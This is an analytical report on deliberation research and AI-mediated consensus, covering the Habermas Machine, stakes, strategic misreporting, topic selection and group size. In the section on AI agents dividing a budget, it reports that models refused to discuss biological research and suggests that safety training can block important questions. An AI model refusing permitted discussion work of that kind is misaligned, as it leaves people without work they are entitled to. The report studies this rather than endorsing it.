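In a second experiment, fifteen new participants met the other person, felt a sample shock and made all 20 choices, but both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. The gap between stated and actual choices may therefore have come mostly from the thin description, which also replaced 20 separate choices with a single question, rather than the lack of real money. However, with groups this small, the study could have missed a fairly large effect of real money. *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, a systematic review, similarly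 associates leaving less to the imagination with hypothetical choices that match real ones.

Deliberation researchers could vary the stakes of the questions they ask. Someone who reads that AI should treat people in all countries equally can agree without giving anything up. They might answer differently after going through several cases in which their own town would lose something under equal treatment.

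Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, removed the personal gain and varied only the consequences for others. They showed 192 psychology students two cages and a 20-second timer. When it ran out, five mice would receive a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. The machine never delivered shocks. Sixteen percent of the students did not press the button, compared with 34 percent of 83 others who imagined the same situation.

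The 192 students had also answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas a week or two earlier, and those answers did not detectably predict what they did in the lab. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting even a fairly weak link, with an odds ratio of 1.74, but it could have missed a weaker one. The students also thought, on average, that it was slightly more likely than not that no shock would come, so the choice was not entirely real to them.

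*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that in a later project with 794 participants and real shocks to people, hypothetical answers did moderately predict whether participants would shock one person to spare two. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain out evenly. Others explained that the two people sitting together at least had each other. The usual trolley problem includes neither consideration, so a researcher who used only that problem would not have learned that people cared about them.

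In all these experiments, people decided alone. A group might have persuaded the £12 participants to be less selfish, or helped them justify their selfishness.

The results also don't show which answer better represents a person's values. Someone who says they would protect a stranger and then keeps the money may have been showing off the first time. Or they may have sincerely held the value and given in to temptation. In that case, an AI system meant to follow people's aspirations and not their flaws should go by the hypothetical answer. Idealized reflection is supposed to remove some of the pressures that real stakes add, so low stakes may make an experiment more like idealized reflection in this respect, even if they also make it less like real politics.

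### Nineteen forums and a measure of shared reasoning

We have to look at real forums to learn how stakes affect discussion. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) compared 19 of them, on subjects such as energy policy, genome editing and a bridge. All took place in Western countries and lasted one to four days. The participants were ordinary citizens in 17 forums and stakeholders in the other two.

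Niemeyer and colleagues measured each forum with what they call the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). It compares how far people agree about the considerations behind an issue with how far they agree about what to do. One forum was a citizens' jury of 12 people on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The calculation works like this:

1. Each participant privately sorts a few dozen statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". One, for example, was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs.
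2. Each participant ranks the policy options. The jury had five, from paving the track to closing it.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their views on the statements (c) and another between their policy rankings (p).
4. They measure how far the pair is from perfect consistency, where c and p are equal:

   d = |c − p| ÷ √2

5. They combine the distances into a score for the group. Smaller distances give a higher score, and random answers give a score near 0.

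Two jurors with c = 0.7 and p = 0.1 have a distance of 0.42. They see the issue in much the same way but want different things done, so something besides those considerations must be influencing at least one of them. Two jurors with c = −0.2 and p = −0.2 have a distance of 0, even though they disagree about almost everything. A group can therefore score well without reaching consensus, so the DRI is quite different from the Habermas Machine's measure of group agreement. A group can also score well if everyone reasons consistently from the same false belief.

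The Bloomfield jury's score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed about much of the background from the start. Niemeyer and colleagues blame their original split over policy on misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, by about 0.11 on average in their main analysis.

The better forums differed from the others mainly in group building, the activities at the start that prepare people to work together. At the lowest of five levels, participants barely met before they began receiving information. At the third, organizers briefed them on how to deliberate. At the fourth, participants worked out their own rules, and one forum at the fifth level added mindfulness training. The average change in the DRI was zero in the four forums at the two lowest levels, 0.13 in the four that got a briefing,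 and 0.20 in the eleven that wrote their own rules.

An hour online leaves little room for anything like this.

### When influence gets in the way

Niemeyer and colleagues also rated each forum's planned impact on policy from 1 (none, for instance because the forum was only for research) to 5 (authorities carry out the decision directly). Greater planned impact raises participants' personal stake and the consequences for others at the same time. Niemeyer and colleagues knew of no evidence for the common assumption that it makes participants take the task more seriously and so deliberate better. They suspected that being close to power might make people act strategically.

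Impact made no detectable difference on its own. Its effect seemed to depend on the complexity of the issue, which the researchers rated from 1 to 4 according to how broad, technical and geographically wide it was. In their fullest model, each extra level of planned impact changes the DRI by:

0.377 − 0.127 × complexity

At a complexity of 1.5, an extra level of impact is associated with a DRI about 0.19 higher. The effect is close to zero at a complexity of 3 and negative at 3.5. At 3.5, moving up three levels, from no impact to a direct advisory role, would lower the DRI by about 0.20, which is more than the average forum gained from deliberating.

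If this is right, raising the stakes of a discussion can make people reason worse together, most of all on complex issues. The question of how to guide a powerful AI system would presumably get the highest rating for complexity.

The finding is fragile, though. The model uses only 16 forums, and the differences are significant only between the highest and lowest levels of planned impact. The model also pools scores from before and after each forum and has no term for whether planned impact affected how much scores improved. Some of the pattern could therefore come from groups that were already more consistent when they arrived.

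The changes alone are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Nine forums dealt with issues rated 3 or higher for complexity and had participants write their own rules. The DRI rose by an average of 0.20 in the five with little or no planned impact and 0.11 in the four with an advisory role. Those four ranged from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.29, so one more forum could noticeably change their average. The only forum with power to decide was a one-day event about a bridge, which had the lowest complexity rating, so the comparison includes no binding decision on a complex issue. Official status also varied among the Citizens' Initiative Reviews, but mostly along with their length.

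Researchers have observed some strategic behavior directly. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the most committed skeptics acted strategically when decision-makers were in the room, then left once they saw that they wouldn't prevail. The group's reasoning improved after they left. The researchers had rated this forum as having no planned impact, so a powerful audience may be enough to prompt strategic behavior. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia drafted a referendum question on the voting system. Late in the process, members came under pressure to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on the vote. Measuring only agreement would have counted that as a success.

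Stakes also affect who takes part. In a Swedish study that supplied two of the forums, the low prospect of direct impact put off people who wanted direct influence. Today's online experiments presumably put off such people too, but a procedure that guided powerful AI would attract them.

### What a participant gains by misstating a view

A participant paid $20 an hour earns the same amount whatever opinion she types. She might soften her opinion to be polite, but she has nothing to gain by exaggerating it. She would have something to gain if her answer helped decide how a powerful AI system behaves.

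Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how cautious an AI system should be. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the system adopts the average, 5. If the person who wants 7 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which she prefers. If the system adopts the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 5 even if she exaggerates. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when people are choosing a single number and each wants the result as close as possible to their honest answer.

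Most decisions about AI involve more than one number. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied the common method of training a model on people's choices between responses. They proved that existing versions designed for people with differing preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case one person answering strategically can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that person gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

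Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with k people, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody gains by being dishonest, can do k times worse than the best possible policy. This follows from a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always obey one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With further assumptions, a median-based method is nearly strategyproof and still approaches the best policy as people and data are added.

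Another remedy is to ignore how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if people can misreport only which option they prefer, and not by how much, this kind of training approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a vote. But strength of feeling is sometimes the most important information for a reflection procedure. In Yudkowsky's proposal, for example, a minority's strong preference might outweigh a majority's weak one. If the system had to ask people how strongly they felt, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

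Researchers could also pay participants to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. The payments would have to be worth more to a participant than the influence gained by lying, and a company whose business depended on the outcome could easily outbid the researchers.

In a very large procedure, one person's answer would hardly affect the result, so most individuals would have little reason to exaggerate or to think carefully. Organizations would have more to gain because they can coordinate thousands of people. In Huang and colleagues' vote on rules for a chatbot, a statement with 90 percent support in both opinion groups would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and be included in the constitution. If a campaign persuaded 50 people in a group of 500 to switch to "disagree", support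 in that group would fall to 80 percent and the score would be 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, just under the cutoff.

The Habermas Machine might also reward exaggeration. Critiques moved its statements towards the minority, and Tessler and colleagues could reasonably take this as a sign of fairness because their participants had no motive to overstate an objection. If the statements had real consequences, people would soon learn that forceful complaints change the text, and members of the majority would start complaining as well.

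Some of the experimental findings should still hold when the stakes are higher. The Habermas Machine could still write clear statements from the opinions it receives, and reflecting with a chatbot should still help people who want to understand the other side. People would also very likely still make errors of reasoning.

The results that depend on people's willingness to give way are the most in doubt. The Habermas Machine increased group agreement among participants who lost nothing by moving towards the others, and the people who accepted their value's position on the moral graph lost nothing if it ranked low. Higher stakes might shrink or reverse these effects, or could increase agreement for a bad reason, as in British Columbia.

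Researchers could measure misstatement directly by first collecting everyone's opinions in private, then telling a random half of the groups that their final statement will become an instruction for a chatbot with thousands of users. Participants would then write their opinions again for the AI mediator. If opinions became more extreme mainly in the groups with real influence, the difference between the two sets of groups would be a fair estimate of how much people exaggerate. The instruction would have to take effect, though, because participants who suspected a bluff would have no reason to exaggerate.

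## Comparisons across topics and tasks: what was left out and what moved

Even if researchers gave participants real influence over a chatbot, they would still have to choose what to ask them, and any average effect would depend on that choice. People might converge on the voting age but not on whether a computer can suffer, in which case we could infer little about the second question from a gain of 8 points on the first.

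### How researchers picked their questions

Tessler and colleagues gave a language model a small set of examples and had it write questions for the Habermas Machine. They then vetted the questions to reduce the risk of provoking offensive comments, which left about 5,500. They vetted them because the system can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write, so a harmful opinion could end up in a group statement. On the remaining questions, groups still disagreed at the start of 77 percent of rounds in the main experiments.

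Klingefjord and colleagues looked for divisive prompts, but their process then avoided the divisive questions. On abortion, for example, they asked how a chatbot should answer a girl who is considering one, rather than whether abortion is wrong.

The process could also resolve a conflict between two values, either because each applied in a different context or because participants judged a third value wiser for balancing both. About 4 percent of the time a conflict remained, and Klingefjord and colleagues left it out of the result. They acknowledge that some questions are "fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics" and have no balancing value. Such questions should show up as cycles, where people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. The study produced one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they combined the results. For questions like these, they suggest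 voting or separate models for people who disagree.

The experiment also tested whether values carry over from one topic to another. Participants saw values from the prompt they had chosen and from the other two, and picked those that would be wise for their own prompt. They picked 38.2 percent of the values from their own prompt and 38.3 percent of the others. These similar rates may overstate how well values generalize, because the software had selected values that resembled what each participant had already said. All three prompts also asked how a chatbot should talk to someone, and a value such as listening carefully suits most conversations.

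### When selection inflates an average

Suppose a procedure raises agreement by 10 points on each of 60 tractable questions and has no effect on 40 stubborn ones. The average over all 100 is 6 points. If vetting removes 30 of the stubborn questions and nothing else, the average over the remaining 70 is:

((60 × 10) + (10 × 0)) ÷ 70 ≈ 8.6 points

More generally, if τ is the effect on a question and s is the chance that the question passes vetting, the error is:

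average over selected questions − average over all questions = Cov(s, τ) ÷ average of s

The covariance, Cov(s, τ), is positive when the questions most likely to pass vetting also tend to be the ones on which people move most. If vetting removed half of the questions on which people move a lot and half of those on which they move little, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 6.

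Choosing easy questions can even lower the average if they are easy because everyone already agrees, since group agreement then has no room to rise. Tessler and colleagues vetted questions for offensiveness rather than tractability, which inflates the result only if the questions that attract abuse are also the ones on which people move least. That seems plausible, but it's also possible that people have rarely discussed those questions calmly and would move further than usual.

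The selection of topics doesn't bias the estimate for the questions people discussed, but the average may mislead when applied to other questions. Reweighting helps less with this problem than with unrepresentative participants. A census records how many people are over 70, but there is no list of the questions a large reflection procedure would face, so researchers can't work out what share of those questions would resemble Brexit.

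### Nine questions in the virtual assembly

All the groups in the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, on topics that earlier participants had rated highly important. This let Tessler and colleagues check whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction. They found some evidence that it did on five questions, which the table shows along with childcare.

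| Statement | Before | After | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal |
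| Provide free childcare from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | Not significant |

Opinion on Brexit did not move at all. The other two questions, on the retirement age and the value of the internet, were not among the five either.

Tessler and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and with nine questions some caution is in order. If deliberation had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one result below the usual 5 percent threshold:

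1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

A strict correction for nine tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.6 percent. The shifts on prisons and asylum easily pass it, but those on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero might not. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the statement. An hour of reading conciliatory prose might make people a little more agreeable in general, although the results on Brexit and childcare count against that explanation. Giving half the groups a reversed statement, such as one about making it harder for asylum seekers to enter, would show whether it is correct.

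The asylum result is the most interesting of the nine because it counts against the idea that only easy topics move. Immigration has divided British voters for decades, and support for easier entry still went from a minority to a bare majority. Something similar happened in Pennsylvania, where voters took part in a Deliberative Poll, the format that America in One Room used. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, support for more visas for low-skilled workers doubled from 25 to 50 percent. It rose from 41 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 9 to 30 percent among Republicans. (Participants in America in One Room also moved a long way on immigration, then mostly moved back over the next ten months.)

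Average views on Brexit may not have moved because people had argued about it for seven years and had already heard everything their group could offer. But an average across the assembly can hide changes within groups. If one group ended up unanimously for rejoining the European Union and another unanimously against, agreement within groups would rise without changing the average. If a procedure had that result on a question about AI, the instructions it produced would depend on who happened to sit together.

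### Agents that agreed immediately

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants rated statements that the AI had written to win their approval. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about what such approval means. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, studied AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals.

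The research began with simulated people. A language model wrote life stories for 368 personas of varied ages, genders and occupations. An agent interviewed each persona, then joined four other agents to draft rules for AI swarms, meaning large numbers of AI agents working together. After each round of messages, a separate AI system called the Policy Writer revised the draft.

The researchers ran 1,000 of these discussions. In every one, the Policy Writer stopped at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

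The personas were satisfied too. They gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and found the rule they most wanted in it 90 percent of the time. But they also gave another group's policy an average of 3.97, and found the rule they most wanted there 69 percent of the time. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required humans to approve some kind of action before the swarm took it. People who want approval for every purchase and people who want it only before a swarm deletes a hospital's records can both accept that rule. Only 35 policies made the more specific commitment to protect agents from punishment for reporting problems.

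Anthis and colleagues wanted a task where disagreement would persist, so they had agents divide a budget instead of drafting. Agents had to split an entire fund among four priorities on one of six topics: biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education or privacy. For the economy, the priorities were growth, laws that protect human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income.

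The researchers compared two budgets by adding up the differences between them and halving the total:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

Two people can both endorse the statement "AI should create prosperity that everyone shares" and still divide the fund differently. If one splits it 60, 20, 10 and 10 among the four priorities and the other splits it 10, 30, 20 and 40, the differences are 50, 10, 10 and 30. The similarity is therefore 50, meaning they agree on how to allocate half of the money.

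However, the budget task isn't a neutral measure of disagreement. Anthis and colleagues worded the priorities so that the personas' preferences would be spread fairly evenly across them, which favors disagreement, the opposite effect of screening out contentious topics. A fixed fund also creates conflict between aims that may not compete in practice, since a school can both teach students how AI works and protect them from misinformation. The real amount of disagreement about AI policy probably lies somewhere between immediate consensus and a lasting dispute over how to divide a budget.

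### Who got their way

Anthis and colleagues then ran 6,000 budget discussions with randomly varied instructions to the agents. They lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. That's under 1 percent of the total, but if the six topics got equal shares, it's about 5 percent of the discussions on the topic that includes bioweapons. An AI system's safety training can therefore prevent discussion of some questions, probably including some of the most important ones.

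In the remaining 5,947, the final budget was closer to a persona's preferences if its agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later in the round or asked for specific numbers. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to rely on logic or on personal stories made no detectable difference.

A repeat with 6,000 discussions among Google models shows how large these advantages are. The final budget was 75.0 percent similar to a persona's own preferences on average, compared with 68.8 percent for budgets from groups in which the persona had no agent. Having an agent in the discussion was therefore worth about 6.2 points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If those effects are steady across the range, an agent writing 100 words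 instead of 5 gained:

0.36 × 9.5 ≈ 3.4 points

The least cooperative agents gained about 3.1 points over the most cooperative, so being long-winded or stubborn helped about half as much as taking part in the discussion.

Exaggeration worked less well. In the main experiment, agents that overstated their persona's preferences had less influence than agents that gave honest numbers, and in the repeat they had about the same. This is mildly good news, because people might gain a lot by exaggerating when the stakes are high. But anyone who learned how the system behaved would instead tell their agent to be long-winded and stubborn.

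### From simulated personas to people

The final experiment involved 746 people recruited through Prolific. Each completed three budget tasks in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf. In the remaining task, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants preferred to speak for themselves. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented. Participants also revised their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation by an agent. No group filled in the budget twice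 without deliberating in between, so some of that movement may be noise, as it was for people who watched an irrelevant video in Li and colleagues' experiment. The small difference between the two processes is more trustworthy, because the same people did both in random order.

None of these people drafted an open-ended policy or talked to another human, so the experiment can't show whether real people would agree on wording as fast as the personas did. They might well not, because language models tend to be accommodating. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's usual views during a debate, and say they don't intend the personas as accurate forecasts of human behavior.

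The simulations are better evidence about AI representatives than about the people they represent. If a future procedure used agents to speak for millions of people, those agents would be language models too, so its designers would have to worry about verbosity and stubbornness for the reasons this study found.

Some evidence from real people suggests that agreement can break down once they see a trade-off. Colorado Politics (2026) describes a deliberation about giving every newborn a government-funded bond that would grow until the child turned 18. Support among Democrats fell from 62 to 21 percent once they understood what the program would cost, a change that could happen without anyone caring less about children. Tessler and colleagues also point out that people may endorse a group statement because they think it describes their disagreement fairly.

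Researchers could easily add a direct test of whether a Habermas Machine session brings participants' priorities closer together. After endorsing a statement about, say, AI and jobs, each participant could privately divide a budget among the aims it mentions. Researchers would then compare these budgets with ones the same people made at the start. If endorsement rose but the budgets stayed as far apart as before, the group would have agreed only on wording.

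### Forums about AI itself

Organizers have also begun to hold forums on AI. The busiest is Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, who led the America in One Room research. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions about people. The topics included AI in the workplace, health care and housing, and who is legally responsible when a system does harm. The lab used control groups of 273 and 67 people to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news.

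A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum organized with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture, preferably by asking users rather than guessing from their location or language.

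Participants may have held some of these conclusions before they took part. Nearly all of Anthis and colleagues' simulated groups also adopted a rule requiring human approval. People seem to like this rule as much as the personas did, but the hard part is deciding how often an agent should interrupt someone to ask.

The evidence on which opinions moved is thinner. An earlier forum on Meta's chatbots substantially changed some opinions and left others unchanged. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) asks readers to treat both as considered judgments, which is reasonable, since someone who hears good objections and keeps their view has still deliberated. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that Deliberative Polling can make people more optimistic about AI, but that it's unclear how much this varies between demographic groups. Participants might become more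 optimistic because they learned what the technology can do, but the change might also depend on who wrote the briefing. Independent academics and nonprofits checked the materials for the forum on AI agents, but a stronger safeguard would be to give some groups a briefing by the companies and others a briefing by their critics, then compare the groups' opinions afterward.

These forums do reach people whom the group experiments with AI mediators and chatbots missed. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum with about 1,000 controls and about 900 participants, who deliberated separately by country in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

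California has tried a more open format, in which any resident can take part. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) describes a questionnaire that ran from May to July, followed by small group discussions. The governor released a report on residents' AI priorities in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), residents most strongly supported having the state hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for safe use. Few people would probably object to any of these. A Miami Herald article on the program names choices that would divide people more, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it.

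### Questions that AI would raise

The topics so far have mostly been public policies or product behavior. A procedure for guiding powerful AI would also have to address other kinds of questions.

One omitted topic is the moral status of digital minds, meaning whether some AI systems could have interests that count for their own sake. Participants in the virtual assembly could draw on what they knew about wages, prisons and childcare, but nobody has comparable experience of being a computer program, and no expert can tell them whether such a program would feel anything. If digital minds matter morally, leaving them out could be a serious injustice, but if they don't, giving them a say would hand influence to whoever builds them. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that their moral graph may do poorly "in contexts where no humans have become wise", and the moral status of digital minds seems to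 be such a context.

Another question is how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Here agreement on wording could be especially misleading. Two people might both endorse keeping the risk of human extinction from AI development "as low as reasonably possible", and researchers who never asked them for a number would record this as consensus, even if one meant a chance of one in a million and the other one in a hundred. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 in the first case and 80 million in the second.

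Another topic is who holds power, including whether AI systems should hold any. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people across 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample doesn't represent any country, but it suggests that the question is already relevant. Disputes over power also resemble the win-lose conflicts for which Klingefjord and colleagues have no answer, because authority given to an AI system, a company or a government is authority that others lose.

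Some people want to put questions like these to the public soon. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would have to decide how much danger to accept for faster progress, while companies with a great deal of money at stake watched. The forums on AI agents and California's exercise are limited preparation for that because they mainly asked what rules and safeguards AI needs. People can answer that question without deciding how fast anyone should build AI.

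## Larger trials and real deployments: more people and stronger AI

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five, but a public decision about how fast to build AI would have to involve far more people. AI mediation seems well suited to this because a language model can process thousands of opinions. The Habermas Machine drafted its statements within seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues think the method could in theory serve hundreds of people deliberating together, since a newer model such as Gemini 1.5 could take in a thousand opinions at once.

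They are very likely right that a model can process that much text. But their experiments measured how people responded to a statement based on five opinions, including their own. People might respond quite differently to a statement based on a thousand.

### What changes when a group grows

The AI's statements averaged 126 words, or about 25 for each member of a group of five. Participants could look for their own view in the text and complain if it was missing. In a group of 1,000, a statement of the same length would have about one word for every eight people. Most participants would find little of their own view in it, and would have little reason to write a critique that the system would weigh against 999 others. Critiques improved the statements in small groups, so the procedure might work less well in a larger one.

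Mistakes would also be harder to catch. An auditor can compare five opinions of average length, 325 words in total, with the group statement in a couple of minutes, but a thousand opinions would come to 65,000 words, or about four and a half hours of reading. A larger and more varied group may also push the system towards vaguer statements, because it looks for ones that people will endorse.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that human attention limits how many people can meaningfully take part, even with an AI mediator. Delegating to agents avoids that limit, but the people themselves may then never reconsider their views. A critique in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that the Habermas Machine removes the friction through which participants come to understand each other's values.

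Members of the Habermas Machine team have since suggested keeping the groups small and combining their results. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But after the first level, the mediator would work from the tables' statements rather than from what individuals said. Suppose 100 participants share an objection, one at each table. If every table's statement leaves it out, the objection disappears, although a tenth of the participants hold it.

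Group size can affect results even when the groups are small. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018, *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*) describes a large Californian event where people at tables of four or fewer were less satisfied than people at bigger tables. It also reports that civil juries with the full twelve members were more likely than smaller ones to affect jurors' later civic engagement. If differences this small can change the results, going from five people to a thousand very likely would too.

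### When groups converge and when they polarize

Evidence from small groups has not settled whether deliberation can address democracy's problems, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that the challenge is now whether it can do so at scale. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviewed 80 studies, from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Deliberation reduced polarization in 31 of them and increased it in 29. The rest found no effect or mixed results.

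The results varied with how the researchers organized the discussion. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because the remaining studies in each row found no conclusive effect.

| Type of discussion | Number of studies | Reduced polarization | Increased polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | 42 | 55% | 26% |
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 27% | 64% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 52% | 24% |
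| Without a facilitator | 25 | 16% | 56% |
| Face to face | 51 | 41% | 31% |
| Online | 14 | 36% | 43% |

In a like-minded group, people mostly hear new arguments for what they already believe, and some take a stronger position to show that they belong. In a mixed group, people raise objections, and a facilitator can make sure that others hear them. This is encouraging for the Habermas Machine, which acts as a kind of facilitator and whose groups usually disagreed at the start. The difference between online and face-to-face discussion is much less informative, because the online studies split six to five.

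The table counts studies without weighing their size or quality, and the conditions overlap. Political scientists tend to use facilitators and mixed groups, and 59 percent of their studies found less polarization, compared with 16 percent of social psychology studies. Researchers in each field may also be more willing to publish the results they expect. According to Gastil, organizers too often leave unsuccessful events out of the scholarly literature, so nobody knows the true success rate.

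Definitions of polarization also differ. About half of the studies that dealt with opinions counted a group's shift towards one extreme as polarization, but the Habermas Machine's measure would count the same shift as agreement. Suppose four people mildly support a policy and one opposes it, and after an hour all five support it strongly. Group agreement has risen from 60 to 100, but many social psychologists would say that the group had polarized. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, the initial majority grew more often than the minority did, so some of the gain in agreement may have come from such shifts.

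Conditions other than the mix of opinions matter too. Gastil contrasts two experiments with like-minded groups. In one, Americans became more extreme while discussing heated issues. In the other, groups had balanced briefings and four hours to talk, and changed their views more thoughtfully. The topic can matter even when the participants and format stay the same. At a British event on criminal justice, the discussion groups' tendency to converge or diverge varied across five issues.

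### One run is not an average

The Habermas Machine's average gain of about 8 points comes from hundreds of rounds, some of which went much better than others. Humanity might run a procedure for guiding powerful AI only once, so its designers would need to know both the average result and how much results vary between runs.

Tessler and colleagues' article doesn't state this spread, but their standard errors give a rough idea of it. A standard error is approximately the spread between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. In the first main experiment it was 1.9 points, and if about 287 rounds contributed one observation each, the spread was:

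1.9 × √287 ≈ 32 points

The other two experiments give similar figures. The 30 points are best treated as an illustration, because the assumption about rounds may be wrong. The team's data are public, so researchers could replace that figure with a direct measurement.

If gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 30, the share of runs that reduce agreement is:

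P(gain < 0) = Φ((0 − 8) ÷ 30) = Φ(−0.27) ≈ 39 percent

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A procedure that increases agreement on average would therefore reduce it in about two runs out of five. The average of 100 independent runs has a standard error of only 3 points, so it would be negative about 0.4 percent of the time.

The share of groups that became more divided is probably lower than 39 percent, because real groups of five don't follow a smooth curve. Their index moves in steps of at least 20 points, and many groups don't move at all. Some of the spread may also come from people answering a little differently each time. Still, many groups could have ended up further apart even with an average gain of 8 points.

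A single run with many more people would be more predictable in one respect, because it would depend much less on who happened to be in the group. If half the population supports a proposal, the share of supporters in a random group of five typically differs from half by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points in a random group of 1,000.

Other accidents affect everyone in the group at once, so adding people does not average them out. The mediator's first draft might present a question about AI and jobs as a matter of fairness rather than cost, and a thousand people would then critique a draft about fairness. An early argument can have a similar effect if later speakers keep responding to it. This is called path dependence, because the result depends on the order of events as well as on people's initial beliefs.

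The two kinds of variation combine like this for a group of n people, where the first term uses groups of five as its starting point:

variance = (variance from who takes part × 5 ÷ n) + variance from shared influences

A standard deviation of 30 means a variance of 900. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 people if different portions of that variance came from shared influences and the average gain stayed at 8 points.

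| Portion from shared influences | Standard deviation with 1,000 people | Chance of reducing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 points | 20% |
| 50% | 21 points | 35% |

If half of the variance comes from shared influences, making the group 200 times larger lowers the risk only from 39 to 35 percent. Nobody has measured that fraction for AI mediation, so a planner can't tell which row of the table applies.

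Organizers can reduce the effect of shared influences. Gastil reports that at the Australian Citizens' Parliament, assigning people to different small groups on different days spread out members' influence on one another. For a decision about AI, organizers could also split a million people into ten separate procedures and act only on conclusions reached in most of the ten. Each procedure would need its own briefings and opening drafts, because shared materials could lead to the same mistake in all ten.

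### A thousand people and an automated moderator

The largest controlled test of automation in a real forum scaled up by adding groups rather than enlarging them. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports on a 2021 national deliberation about climate and energy. 962 Americans deliberated in 104 video groups of about ten, while 661 controls only answered the surveys.

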